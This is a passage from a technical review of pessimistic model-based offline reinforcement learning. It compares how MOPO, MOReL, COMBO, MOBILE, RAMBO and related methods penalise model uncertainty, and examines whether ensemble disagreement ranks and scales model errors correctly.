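MOPO doesn't end a rollout when it enters a region where the model is uncertain, so the policy may still cross that region if the rewards beyond it are high enough. A crossing that incurs a total penalty of 5 is worthwhile if it adds 0.2 to the reward on every later step, which comes to about 20 over an effective horizon of 100.

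### Where practice departs from the proof

Yu and colleagues write that their estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees". The proof requires the largest predicted standard deviation to be at least as large as the model's error, but nothing ensures that it is. The predicted standard deviation is also meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, the noise in the environment, while the danger for an offline policy comes from epistemic uncertainty.

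Later work often blurs this distinction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the uncertainty in methods like MOPO as ensemble disagreement. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the largest standard deviation and says it represents epistemic uncertainty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that researchers have interpreted the penalty as measuring aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty or both.

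Predicted noise might still reveal model error because, in a noiseless simulator, the squared error that a network's variance learns to match comes only from how badly the network fits the data. But the variance is unreliable away from the data. Taking the largest of the seven networks' figures makes it more likely that at least one indicates a problem there, but doesn't guarantee it.

Yu and colleagues compared their estimator, the largest standard deviation predicted by any network in the ensemble, with ensemble disagreement, measured as the largest distance between any network's mean prediction and the average of the means. The two performed almost equally on two of the standard datasets. They were also compared on two tasks that require behaviour missing from the data. In one, HalfCheetah has to jump as it runs, and in the other an ant has to run at an angle of 30 degrees to its recorded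 direction. Predicted standard deviation gave average returns of 4,017 and 2,531 on these tasks, and disagreement gave 3,577 and 2,256. With six training runs each and a standard deviation of 461 for disagreement on the jumping task, these results favour predicted standard deviation at most slightly. Using the ensemble's average standard deviation instead of the largest made no clear difference on the jumping task.

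The weight doesn't come from the proof either. Yu and colleagues tried weights of 1 and 5 with rollouts of one and five steps, and reported the best final performance on each dataset. They used other weights for two of the twelve datasets, so the final weights ranged from 0.5 to 5. These are 20 to 200 times smaller than the theory's weight, but the penalty isn't necessarily weaker by that factor, because a standard deviation and a total variation error are on different scales. Picking the weight with the best score requires running each candidate policy in the real environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

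The best weight also varies a lot between tasks. Lu and colleagues used an automatic search to select the weight, rollout length, number of networks and estimator for each dataset. On three datasets, the best configuration found used MOPO's estimator with weights of 4.56, 5.90 and 39.08, while Yu and colleagues had used a weight of 1 on all three. With other estimators, the selected weights were as low as 0.21.

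Lu and colleagues also tried adjusting λ automatically during training to hold the penalty to the same constraint value for every task. With this rule, 20-step rollouts and a different estimator, the average benchmark score was 49.0, compared with 34.2 for MOPO with weights tuned for each task. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the rule, but it suggests that tuning by hand for each task isn't always necessary.

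Finally, the theorem is about the policy with the highest penalised return. Soft actor-critic, using neural networks and short rollouts, may not find it. The lower bound would still hold, since it applies to every policy, but the guarantee of doing nearly as well as other policies would weaken by the gap in penalised return between the best policy and the one found.

### One choice under three weights

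A single decision shows why the weight needs tuning. Action A has a predicted and true reward of 5, with an uncertainty of 0.1. Action B has a predicted reward of 8 and an uncertainty of 2, but its true reward is 3. The policy can also stop, which gives a reward of 0 with no uncertainty.

| λ | Penalised reward of A | Penalised reward of B | Choice | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 6 | B | 3 |
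| 2 | 4.8 | 4 | A | 5 |
| 60 | −1 | −112 | Stop | 0 |

At a weight λ of 1, the policy still exploits the model's error. At 60, the penalty for even a small uncertainty about a good action exceeds its reward, so the policy does nothing. Any weight between about 1.6 and 50 makes the policy correctly choose A. The range is this wide because u is twenty times larger for B than for A. If u were 0.1 for both, B would score higher than A at every weight, and raising λ could only make the policy do nothing.

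At a weight of 2, the penalised reward of B is 4, which is still above its true reward of 3. The penalised model therefore isn't a lower bound, and wouldn't be until λ reached 2.5. The policy still chooses well because A now ranks above B, as it does in reality. So a weight can prevent exploitation even when it is too small for the proof to apply.

The same trade-off appears with a learned model of the ANYmal robot. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) trained policies in such a model with several penalty weights. Without a penalty, the policy earned a higher reward in the model but visited more uncertain states. Larger weights reduced both and narrowed the gap between the reward in the model and that in a physics simulator. A narrower gap doesn't by itself mean a better policy, since lowering the reward in the model can also close it.

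### Does the proof justify the method?

The NeurIPS 2020 reviewers of the paper by Yu and colleagues doubted that subtracting uncertainty from the reward protects the policy. One called the bound "very loose in general" because the weight λ is far larger than the largest possible reward. The reviewer blamed this looseness on the assumption about V, which allows for the worst possible value function, and asked for an analysis of how model errors affect the values that actually occur.

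The same reviewer objected to the estimator because the benchmark simulators are deterministic, so the true aleatoric uncertainty is zero. If penalising it improves the scores, then either something other than the theory explains the improvement or the benchmarks are a poor test of offline learning. Another reviewer saw a "vast chasm" between the theory and the algorithm, and wrote that without the theory, MOPO amounts to "we tried this regularisation and it worked".

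The bound is loose mostly because Yu and colleagues assume so little. Lobel and Parr show that any bound that assumes only limited rewards must allow for very large losses. A weight below 99 can be enough, because the lower bound holds for a given policy whenever the penalties along its imagined rollouts add up to at least the total of γG. For the robot that falls on 1% of steps, a weight of 49.75 is enough, and where the model's mistakes hardly change the value, a weight below 1 might be. But G depends on the true value function, so nobody can check from a fixed dataset whether a tuned weight is large enough.

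The complaint about the gap between the proof and the practical estimator is harder to answer. The proof shows why the penalty belongs on each step's reward, and why it should grow with the model's error instead of with distance from the data. That is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular policy trained with the practical estimator, and Yu and colleagues don't claim that it does. They describe prediction intervals with strong guarantees as a challenge beyond the scope of their work. The paper was still accepted because the reviewers judged that its empirical results and the novelty of its theory outweighed these limitations.

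In small problems with finitely many states and actions, an algorithm can count how often each state-action pair occurs in the data and calculate how far the observed average could plausibly be from the true value. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a pessimistic algorithm that bases its penalty on Bernstein-style bounds, which use the number of samples and their variance. Counting doesn't work for the ANYmal robot, because its state consists of 45 continuous numbers and the same state almost never occurs twice.

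Later work on neural networks has moved towards the finer analysis that the first reviewer asked for. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts MOPO with MOBILE, a method from 2023. MOPO penalises uncertainty about the next state, whether or not it matters for the task. MOBILE samples possible next states, computes the value target for each, and penalises the uncertainty in those targets. If the model's prediction of where a robot's foot will land is uncertain but every likely landing spot is equally good, MOBILE subtracts almost nothing, while MOPO still subtracts a penalty.

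## What other ways are there to make model rollouts pessimistic?

MOPO lowers the reward at steps where the model's predictions are uncertain and leaves the rest of the rollout unchanged. Other methods add pessimism by changing what the model predicts after such a step, the length of the rollout, the value function, or the choice of model. These methods differ in how good an uncertainty estimate they need, and some need none.

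### A state the policy can't leave

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), which appeared at about the same time as MOPO, changes the dynamics. It divides all state-action pairs into known and unknown. After a known pair, the learned model predicts the next state as usual. An unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the policy can never leave and which gives a low reward at every step.

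In the theory, HALT gives the lowest possible reward. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, HALT is worth −100. An unknown action with an immediate reward of 0.9 then has a value of 0.9 + 0.99 × (−100) = −98.1. No real state can be worth less than HALT, so the policy gains nothing from the model's mistakes about what follows that action.

To detect unknown pairs, Kidambi and colleagues train four networks on the same data, with different random starting weights and differently ordered batches. They measure disagreement as the largest distance between any two networks' predictions:

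disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖

A pair is unknown if this exceeds a threshold, which they set from the disagreements on the recorded data:

threshold = mean + b · standard deviation

If the recorded disagreements have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01, setting b to 5 gives a threshold of 0.07. Setting b to 0 would make the detector reject every recorded pair with above-average disagreement. Kidambi and colleagues tried values of b from 0 up to the value that makes the threshold equal the largest disagreement in the dataset, at which every recorded pair counts as known.

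Their practical version ends the rollout at the first unknown pair and gives a single large negative reward, such as 50 below the lowest reward in the data for Hopper and 100 below it for Ant. A rollout that reaches no unknown pair runs for 400 or 500 steps, compared with one or five in MOPO.

MOPO's soft penalty lets a policy cross an uncertain region if the rewards beyond it outweigh the penalty. MOReL instead ends the rollout with a large penalty at any pair it flags as uncertain, so one wrongly flagged pair can block a good route completely. Below the threshold, however, MOReL subtracts nothing, so a policy can exploit any model error that the detector misses. Two pairs with nearly equal uncertainty can also be treated very differently if the threshold falls between them. The result therefore depends heavily on b, and Kidambi and colleagues chose their settings by running policies in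 the real environment.

Their guarantee has one part for each of these weaknesses. Let α be the largest total variation error on any known pair, and let rewards lie between −R and R. Let T be the number of steps that the best possible policy π\* takes in the real environment before it reaches an unknown pair. If training finds the best policy π̂ in the pessimistic model, and the model has the right starting states, then

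true return of π\* − true return of π̂ ≤ 4γRα/(1−γ)² + 2R/(1−γ) · E[γᵀ]

The term with T is the return that may be lost by avoiding unknown pairs. With R at 1 and γ at 0.99, it is zero if the best policy never meets an unknown pair, about 1.3 if it meets one after 500 steps, and about 73 if it meets one after 100. The term with α allows for errors on known pairs and equals 39,600α. An error of 1% makes this term 396, but returns can differ by at most 200, so the bound then guarantees nothing. To bring the term down to 10, α has to be about 0.00025.

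The theorem also counts a pair as known only if the model's error there is guaranteed to be at most α, and agreement between four networks does not guarantee this. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a guarantee for a variant of MOReL that also learns the reward and defines the known pairs in a way that is easier to construct.

A better algorithm could not entirely eliminate the loss caused by missing data. Kidambi and colleagues describe environments in which every method that learns only from the dataset must lose a comparable amount, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor.

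They also ran their algorithm without HALT, on data from partly trained policies. On Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the real return could fall quickly after a few hundred policy updates. With HALT, the real return rose almost steadily, and the return in the pessimistic model never went far above it.

### Cutting the rollout without a punishment

A method can also stop a rollout at a doubtful step and attach no low reward. This looks similar to MOReL, but it has a very different effect on the value function. Take the earlier example of a step with a reward of 0.9, where the value function rates the next position at 80:

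| Treatment of the next position | Training target |
|---|---|
| Rollout continues | 0.9 + 0.99 × 80 = 80.1 |
| Rollout stops here (a cut) | 0.9 + 0.99 × 80 = 80.1 |
| Terminal state worth 0 | 0.9 |
| HALT, worth −100 | −98.1 |

Cutting a rollout short only stops the imagined steps. The value function still estimates the reward that would follow, as it does at the end of any short rollout. Declaring the state terminal removes all later reward, but even that is not always pessimistic. If every step gives a reward of −1, as in a race to a target, a terminal state worth zero is the best state available, and the policy will head for it. MOReL avoids this by making its HALT state worse than anything in the data.

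Pan, He and colleagues (2020), in *Trust the Model When It Is Confident*, give a theoretical case for cutting. They picture a rollout that runs in the model for H steps, until it meets a pair where the model is unreliable, and then continues in the real environment. The true value of the starting pair is at least the average of

H discounted imagined rewards, each minus a penalty for model error, + γᴴ · Q(s_H, a_H)

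where Q is the true value at the point of the cut. In practice a learned estimate has to stand in for it. Pan and colleagues keep collecting real data, which can correct that estimate. An offline method can't. Once it has discarded the doubtful step, no imagined transition trains the value of that step, and the dataset may contain nothing like it. If the network happens to rate it at 80 when it is worth 20, the 80 remains and bootstrapping spreads it backwards. Cutting a rollout limits how far model errors compound, but it doesn't by itself stop value overestimation. (NEUBAY, the method in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, nevertheless truncates offline rollouts without a penalty.)

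M2AC, the method that Pan and colleagues built from this theory, ranks each batch of imagined transitions by uncertainty and keeps only the most certain ones, rather than using a fixed threshold. With rollouts of up to ten steps, it keeps 45% of the transitions at the first step and under 5% at the tenth. The uncertainty score compares the prediction of the network that produced the transition with the combined prediction of all the other networks. M2AC also subtracts 0.001 times the score from the reward.

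The main version of M2AC discards a doubtful transition but continues the rollout from the state it led to, and may keep later steps. On a HalfCheetah task with noisy actions, this worked better than stopping the rollout, and Pan and colleagues attributed the difference to the greater variety of imagined data. Continuing is less risky than it sounds because the value function learns from single transitions, so the model can still make a good prediction from a state that a bad prediction led to. On the standard simulated robots, MBPO performed much worse when its rollouts were longer than one step, while M2AC still performed well with rollouts of up to ten steps and sometimes improved as they got longer.

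Ranking only requires the score to put transitions in roughly the right order. But M2AC keeps the same share of transitions however accurate the model is, so if every prediction in a batch is poor, it still trains on the least poor ones.

*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* presents MACURA, a method that replaces the ranking with an adaptive threshold. Rollouts start from recorded states, so the uncertainty of their first steps shows what is normal near the data. MACURA takes the 95th percentile of this first-step uncertainty, averages it over all rounds so far, and multiplies it by a factor ξ to get the threshold. A rollout ends after ten steps, or earlier if a step's uncertainty reaches the threshold, in which case MACURA discards that step.

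The threshold tended to start high and fall as the model improved, and fixing it in advance made training unstable. Replacing MACURA's uncertainty measure, an average over all pairs of networks, with M2AC's score also made training unstable. A threshold depends on the size of the uncertainty estimates as well as their order, so it requires steadier estimates than a ranking does.

The factor ξ still needs tuning for each task. A high ξ let the policy exploit the model, as expected. A low ξ also destabilised training, probably because the value function overfitted to the little imagined data that remained. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* also argues against adding a reward penalty when new data is available, since a penalty discourages the policy from visiting the places where data would improve the model. This argument doesn't apply to offline training, where the policy can't collect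 new data.

Some offline methods therefore combine reward penalties with truncated rollouts. In *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model*, Liu, Xie and Xiong (2026) train automated vehicles to ease congestion at a motorway on-ramp, using about a million recorded transitions from a traffic simulator. They lower the reward where the models in their ensemble disagree, and they also truncate the rollout. With several vehicles, it is harder to judge whether the data support a prediction, because each vehicle's action may be common in the data even when the combination of actions is missing.

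### Lowering the values directly

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, dispense with the uncertainty estimate. On tasks that require new behaviour, they found that the networks' predicted uncertainty was a poor guide to the model's real error. COMBO instead treats all imagined experience with suspicion. It trains the value function to minimise

β · (average Q on imagined steps − average Q on recorded steps) + ½ · average (Q − target)²

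The squared error pulls each value towards the usual bootstrapped target. The part with β pushes values down on imagined pairs and up on recorded ones. If the value of every pair could move independently, the result would be

Q = target − β · (ρ − d) / m

where ρ is the pair's share of the imagined steps, d is its share of the recorded steps, and m is its share of the mixture used for training. Suppose the mixture is half real and half imagined, with the current policy generating the imagined half:

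| Where the pair occurs | Change to its target |
|---|---|
| Only in imagined steps | −2β |
| Twice as often in imagined steps | −0.67β |
| Equally often in both | 0 |
| Only in recorded steps | +2β |

COMBO builds on conservative Q-learning (CQL), a model-free method that lowers the values of unrecorded actions in recorded states. COMBO mostly lowers values in states generated by its model, so it can be less pessimistic than CQL about states in the dataset.

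Yu, Kumar and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm and a door. The data came from policies rewarded for opening the door, and the new policy had to close it. COMBO succeeded in 98% of attempts, MOPO in 66% and MOReL in 43%. COMBO's implementation largely follows MOPO's except in how it trains the value function, so the comparison between those two is fairly direct.

The weakness of the rule is that the model can be accurate even where data is rare. COMBO lowers the values just beyond the data by the same amount whether the model predicts perfectly there or is badly wrong. Its lower bound also requires a large enough β and applies only to the average value over the starting states, so individual states can still have values that are too high.

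COMBO can choose β and the share of real data without running the policy. It trains with a few candidate settings and picks the one with the lowest Q on imagined steps relative to recorded steps. But raising β lowers this difference, so the rule would tend to favour the most pessimistic candidate, whether or not the task needs that much pessimism.

MOBILE (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*) keeps an uncertainty estimate but applies it to the value target instead of the next state. It penalises the spread between the targets that the ensemble's models give. If the value function assigns values of 79, 80 and 81 to three predicted landing spots for a foot, the standard deviation is 1. If it assigns 60, 80 and 100, the standard deviation is 20, even if the spots are no further apart. Sun and colleagues report that this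 spread is much closer to the true error in the target than earlier penalties, which they found to be loose bounds on that error.

The estimate now depends on the value function as well as the model. If the value function wrongly rates a dangerous landing spot at 80 like the others, the spread is small and the penalty disappears where it is needed. The spread is also noisy because it comes from a few random samples, ten in MOBILE. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* shows one way to remove the noise, which is to calculate how each layer of the value network changes the mean and variance of the predicted next state. This takes two passes through the network instead of ten. The calculation ignores correlations between the network's units because tracking them would take too much computation. Training converged faster than with sampling,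 and final performance was about the same.

In *VIPO*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) use inconsistent value estimates earlier, by training the dynamics model to reduce the inconsistency as well as to fit the recorded transitions.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

All these methods start from one fitted model, or one ensemble, and correct for its errors. A more general approach considers every model that could plausibly have produced the data and judges each policy by its return in the worst of them:

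choose π to maximise the minimum, over plausible models M, of J(π, M)

Here J(π, M) is the return of π in model M. Control theorists and operations researchers call a decision problem of this kind a *robust Markov decision process*, or robust MDP. Suppose three models fit the data about equally well:

| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow walk | 60 | 58 | 62 | 60 | 58 |
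| Brisk walk | 78 | 74 | 79 | 77 | 74 |
| Run | 96 | 45 | 99 | 80 | 45 |

Running has the best average, but it earns only 45 if Model 2 is right. The max-min rule selects the brisk walk, which earns at least 74 whichever model is right. If Model 3 is right, the brisk walk earns 20 less than running.

MOPO and MOReL approximate the same worst case over plausible models, but use only one model. MOPO subtracts a large enough penalty from the predicted reward, and MOReL assumes a bad enough outcome, to cover whatever another plausible model might predict.

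Rigter and colleagues introduced RAMBO in 2022. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* summarises it as training the model adversarially to minimise the value function. Training alternates between improving the policy in the current model and adjusting the model so that the policy does worse. A second training term keeps the model close to the recorded transitions, because otherwise it could predict bad outcomes everywhere. This term prevents overly pessimistic predictions where the data is dense but does not constrain the model where there is no data, so the model becomes pessimistic outside the data support without any estimate of uncertainty.

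Gradient descent on a neural network may miss the worst plausible model, and the policy's return in the model it finds is then not a guaranteed lower bound on the true return. The weight of the adversarial term also determines how far the model can depart from the data, and theory gives no practical value for this weight.

### What the data has to cover

The max-min form makes it easy to see what pessimism can guarantee. Assume the real environment is one of the plausible models. The worst-case return of any policy is then no higher than its true return. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest worst-case return. For every other policy π,

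true return of π̂ ≥ worst-case return of π̂ ≥ worst-case return of π

So the return of π̂ can fall short of that of π by at most the gap between π's true and worst-case returns. All plausible models must fit the data, so they make similar predictions wherever data is plentiful. If the data covers what one good policy does, the models predict similar returns for it, so the gap is small and π̂ is nearly as good. The data doesn't have to cover bad policies, because differences between the models' predictions only lower those policies' worst-case returns.

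Uehara and Sun proved a result of this kind in 2022 for models that fit the data nearly as well as the best available model. The usual measure of coverage divides how often the good policy visits a pair by how often that pair occurs in the dataset. If the policy spends 10% of its time on pairs that make up 0.1% of the data, the ratio is 100, and the guarantee needs correspondingly more data.

Jin and colleagues had proved a similar result for penalties in 2021. Suppose that, with high probability, a penalty Γ(s, a) is at least as large as the error in the bootstrapped target for every pair. Over an episode of H steps, the learned policy then falls short of the best one by at most

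2 · (expected sum of Γ over the H steps of the best policy)

If Γ is 0.01 at each of 100 steps that the best policy takes, the shortfall is at most 2. A penalty of 1,000 on a state-action pair that this policy never visits doesn't change the bound. The bound resembles MOPO's guarantee, except that it sums the penalties along the best policy's path in the real environment instead of in the model.

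The data limits these guarantees. Kidambi and colleagues trained MOReL on two datasets of equal size for each robot, one from an untrained policy and one from a partly trained policy. On Hopper, the learned policy's return was 2,354 with the untrained policy's data and 3,642 with the partly trained policy's. On HalfCheetah, the returns were 2,698 and 6,028, in the same order. An untrained policy rarely takes the actions a good runner takes, so pessimism keeps the new policy away from many of the actions it needs.

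### Averaging over the pessimistic models

Judging a policy by the single worst model can be too cautious, since one badly fitted network can rule out a good action. In *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026) instead average over several pessimistic models. Their method, PhyB, trains a pool of models and draws N of them at random. For each state and action, it ranks the N models by the value they predict after the step and keeps the k lowest. It then averages those values with weights proportional to exp(−q/τ), where q is a model's predicted value and the temperature τ controls how evenly the weights are spread.

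Suppose five models predict values of 80, 78, 75, 60 and 30, and k is 3. PhyB keeps the three lowest values, 75, 60 and 30. At a temperature of 20, their weights are 0.08, 0.17 and 0.75, which gives a weighted average of 38.6. A temperature near zero would give 30, the worst case, and a very high one would give 55, the plain average of the three. If all five models predicted 80, the result would be 80 at any temperature. PhyB needs no separate penalty for each state and action, because the value falls when the models disagree about what comes next.

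The ranking is redone at every step, which itself adds some pessimism. Suppose one model predicts that the robot's left foot will slip and another predicts that the right foot will. With k = 1, both feet slip in the rollout, although no single model predicts that. Raising k reduces this pessimism, while raising N tends to make the estimate more pessimistic because a larger sample is more likely to include a very pessimistic model. The "regularized" in the title refers to a separate safeguard, which keeps each new policy close to a slowly changing reference policy.

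Lin and colleagues describe the resulting estimate as a strict lower bound on the true return if the true dynamics are certain to be among the N models. Even then, their theorem allows an overestimate of up to τγ · log k/(1−γ). This is zero when k is 1, but with k at 3, τ at 1 and γ at 0.99 it is about 109, which exceeds the highest possible return if rewards are at most 1. The condition is also demanding. Lin and colleagues argue that it is easy to meet with good data coverage and a large pool of models, but offline methods need pessimism mainly where coverage is poor. They used fixed hyperparameters across their benchmarks, which avoids some of the tuning on the real environment that MOPO and MOReL relied on.

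| Method | Place of the pessimism | Uncertainty signal | Main tuned quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | Reward | Largest predicted standard deviation | Penalty weight, rollout length |
| MOReL | Dynamics | Largest distance between two networks' predictions | Threshold, reward for HALT |
| M2AC | Selection of imagined steps | One network compared with the rest | Share kept, rollout length, small reward penalty |
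| MACURA | Rollout length | Average difference between pairs of networks | Threshold factor ξ |
| COMBO | Value function | None; compares imagined with recorded data | Weight β, share of real data |
| MOBILE | Value target | Spread of targets across models | Penalty weight, number of samples |
| RAMBO | Training of the model | None; searches for a worse model that fits the data | Weight of the adversarial term |
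| PhyB | Choice among models | Differences in predicted next value | N, k, temperature |

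## Does ensemble disagreement show how wrong the model is?

Any method that penalises or cuts uncertain steps needs an uncertainty estimate that is high where the model is wrong. The estimates can rank the errors in the wrong order or be the wrong size. Suppose three imagined steps have true errors of 1, 2 and 4. Estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 are ten times too small, but a penalty weight λ of 10 corrects this. Estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.21 are also in the right order, but no weight suits all three. A weight of 19 makes the penalty about right for the step with the largest error but nearly double what it should be for the other two. If the estimates are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, raising λ increases the penalty most for the most accurate step.

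A method like M2AC only ranks steps by disagreement, so it is nearly enough for disagreement to be higher where the model's error is larger. MOPO subtracts the penalty from the reward, so its penalties also need to be roughly proportional to the errors.

Researchers usually compare the order of the estimates with the order of the errors using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated. Pearson's correlation measures how close the relation is to a straight line. Multiplying every estimate by ten changes neither correlation, so they can't be used to check whether the estimates are the right size. That can be checked with *coverage*, the share of outcomes that fall within a chosen number of predicted standard deviations of the prediction. If errors follow a bell curve with the predicted standard deviation, 68% of outcomes fall within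 one standard deviation (one sigma) and 95% within two.

### Which penalty follows the error best?

Lu and colleagues computed six penalties from the same ensembles. Three were MOPO's largest predicted standard deviation, MOReL's largest distance between two predictions, and M2AC's comparison of one network with the rest. The fourth was how much the networks differed in the log-probability they assigned to a next state drawn from one of them. The last two were the standard deviation and the variance of the ensemble treated as one distribution, the average of its members' bell curves. Both include predicted noise as well as disagreement. For example, if two networks each predict a standard deviation of 0.3 and their means are 0 and 0.8, the combined variance is 0.09 from noise plus 0.16 from disagreement, or 0.25, and the combined standard deviation is 0.5.

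In one test, Lu and colleagues trained the ensemble on one dataset and measured its errors on other datasets for the same simulated robot. The other test was closer to what a penalty has to deal with. They trained policies in the model without a penalty and picked the five whose returns it overestimated most. They then set MuJoCo to each state in those policies' imagined rollouts, applied the same action, and compared the real next state with the predicted one. This gives the model's one-step error at the states an exploiting policy visits, which is the error that MOPO's proof is about. The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the error:

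| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest distance between predictions (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Combined standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Combined variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
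| Spread of log-probabilities | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| One network against the rest (M2AC) | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The combined standard deviation did best or tied for best in every column, though its lead over the penalties from MOPO and MOReL was small. M2AC's score was almost useless here. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because its designers meant it for learning with new data, where the datasets are much smaller.

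On HalfCheetah, every useful penalty ranked errors less well once a policy had exploited the model. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) describes a similar decline for five predictors built on a shared image encoder. The predictors' disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the error on behaviour like the training data, but 0.027 on random behaviour, which is too close to zero to tell whether the two were related.

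Lu and colleagues also tested whether the penalties track the model's error or only the distance from the data, measured to the nearest recorded state and action. They marked the 10% of imagined steps with the largest errors, then calculated how often a marked step had a higher penalty than an unmarked one. For the combined standard deviation, this was 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they instead marked the 10% of steps furthest from the data, it was 79%. For the most extreme 1%, the figures were nearly equal, at 93% for error and 90% for distance.

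Model errors along a rollout came in spikes, and after a spike the model could return to accurate predictions, even far from the data. A penalty that tracks model error therefore lets the policy use accurate regions that a penalty based on distance from the data would keep it out of.

### Tuning the penalty, the ensemble and the rollout

A penalty's size also depends on the number of networks. MOPO's penalty uses the largest of the networks' uncertainty estimates, so adding a network can raise it but never lower it, and a weight that suits seven networks may be too high with twelve. The combined standard deviation changed much less with ensemble size. No single ensemble size gave the best ranking of errors on every dataset.

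Lu and colleagues' automatic search also covered the choice of penalty and the rollout length. It raised the average score on twelve D4RL datasets from 34.2 to 65.2, close to the published averages for MOReL and COMBO. The improvement was statistically significant on nine datasets. The search often selected rollouts of more than 35 steps, far longer than MOPO's.

Much of this gain came from changing settings other than the estimator. On Hopper's medium-expert data, the score rose from 24.9 to 105.8 with MOPO's own estimator, after the search changed the penalty weight, used twelve networks instead of seven, and lengthened rollouts to 43 steps. Like MOPO's tuning, the search relied on scores from the real environment.

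One result from the search shows that size matters as well as order. The combined variance is the square of the combined standard deviation, so the two rank steps almost identically, but a step with four times the standard deviation of another has sixteen times the variance. On Hopper, the standard deviation gave high scores and the variance never did, while the variance did better on HalfCheetah. The search could choose any weight between 1 and 100 for either, so a constant factor is unlikely to explain the difference.

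### Right order, wrong size

Correlations can't show how large an uncertainty estimate should be, and Lu and colleagues didn't measure coverage. Singh (2026) measured it in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* for the ANYmal model of Li and colleagues. That model has five output heads that each predict the next state, and the penalty is the standard deviation of their predictions, with a weight of 1. Singh used the code, trained model and data that Li and colleagues released. The data cover 200 seconds of simulated walking, enough for 20 separate test runs of up to 368 predicted steps.

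Over 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. This overstates what the ensemble adds, because errors tend to grow along any rollout, and anything else that grows with time, even a step counter, will correlate with them. Disagreement still ranked errors better than the step number did at every rollout length of eight steps or more. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), Singh reports a correlation of 0.42 when comparing steps within the same rollout and at the same depth, which is a better guide to the ensemble's contribution.

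Ensemble disagreement was far too small to match the model's actual error. A well-calibrated sigma would contain 68% of outcomes, but only 16% fell within one sigma of the prediction at one step ahead, and only 4.6% at 100 steps. To reach 68%, Singh had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 at one step, by 31 at 100 steps and by 42 at 368 steps.

A larger λ could correct for a constant factor of 6.6, but Singh points out that no single λ can correct for a factor that grows along the rollout. A λ that suits the first step makes the penalty at step 100 about 4.7 times too small, while one that suits step 100 makes the penalty at the first step about 4.7 times too large.

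How much this matters depends on which error the penalty has to cover. Each term in MOPO's telescoping lemma compares the model with reality over a single step from the same imagined state. Singh's figure for step 100 compares a whole imagined run with a recorded one, so it also includes the errors of the 99 earlier steps, which the lemma counts separately. Singh also draws this distinction and treats the shortfall at one step as the fairer test of a MOPO-style penalty. But the growing factor counts against Li and colleagues' statement that their uncertainty is "effectively propagated over long horizons".

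Nobody has measured whether the one-step factor also varies between imagined states. If it does, no single λ would be right, even by the lemma's standard. Measuring this would require a replay test like that of Lu and colleagues, with a physics engine started from each imagined state.

### Why the sizes are wrong

Each head of the ANYmal model also predicts a variance, meant to capture noise in the robot's motion. Li and colleagues took its low values as a sign that there was little noise. Singh traced them to the training loss. Chua and colleagues' loss, described earlier, is smallest when the variance matches the typical squared error. The released code instead draws a random sample from the predicted bell curve and squares its distance from the recorded outcome y. On average this gives

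(μ − y)² + σ²

which is smallest when σ is zero, however noisy the data are. Singh tested this on artificial data with known noise. The predicted standard deviation came out 22 times too small, while the loss that Chua and colleagues used gave nearly the right level. In the released model, the predicted standard deviation was 1,827 times smaller than the error one step ahead.

This collapse in predicted variance doesn't affect the ANYmal penalty, which doesn't use that variance. But training MOPO's networks with the same loss would nearly eliminate MOPO's penalty, which consists of predicted standard deviations.

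The ensemble disagreement is too small partly because the five heads share one trunk, the large recurrent network that processes the robot's recent history. The trunk holds 89% of the parameters each head uses. The heads can differ only in how they map the trunk's output to predictions, so any information the trunk loses is unavailable to all of them.

Singh also trained ensembles of fully separate networks. On unseen episodes, their ratio of error to disagreement at 100 steps was 1.8 times better than that of ensembles with a shared trunk, but they were still overconfident. Separate networks have many more parameters in total, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a trunk.

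The size of disagreement can be arbitrary even for separate networks. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) shows in a simplified setting that, where the data don't determine a prediction, the spread between networks comes from their random starting weights. Doubling the scale of those weights quadruples the variance across the ensemble, even though the data are the same. Where training fully determines the prediction, the spread can fall below the true uncertainty.

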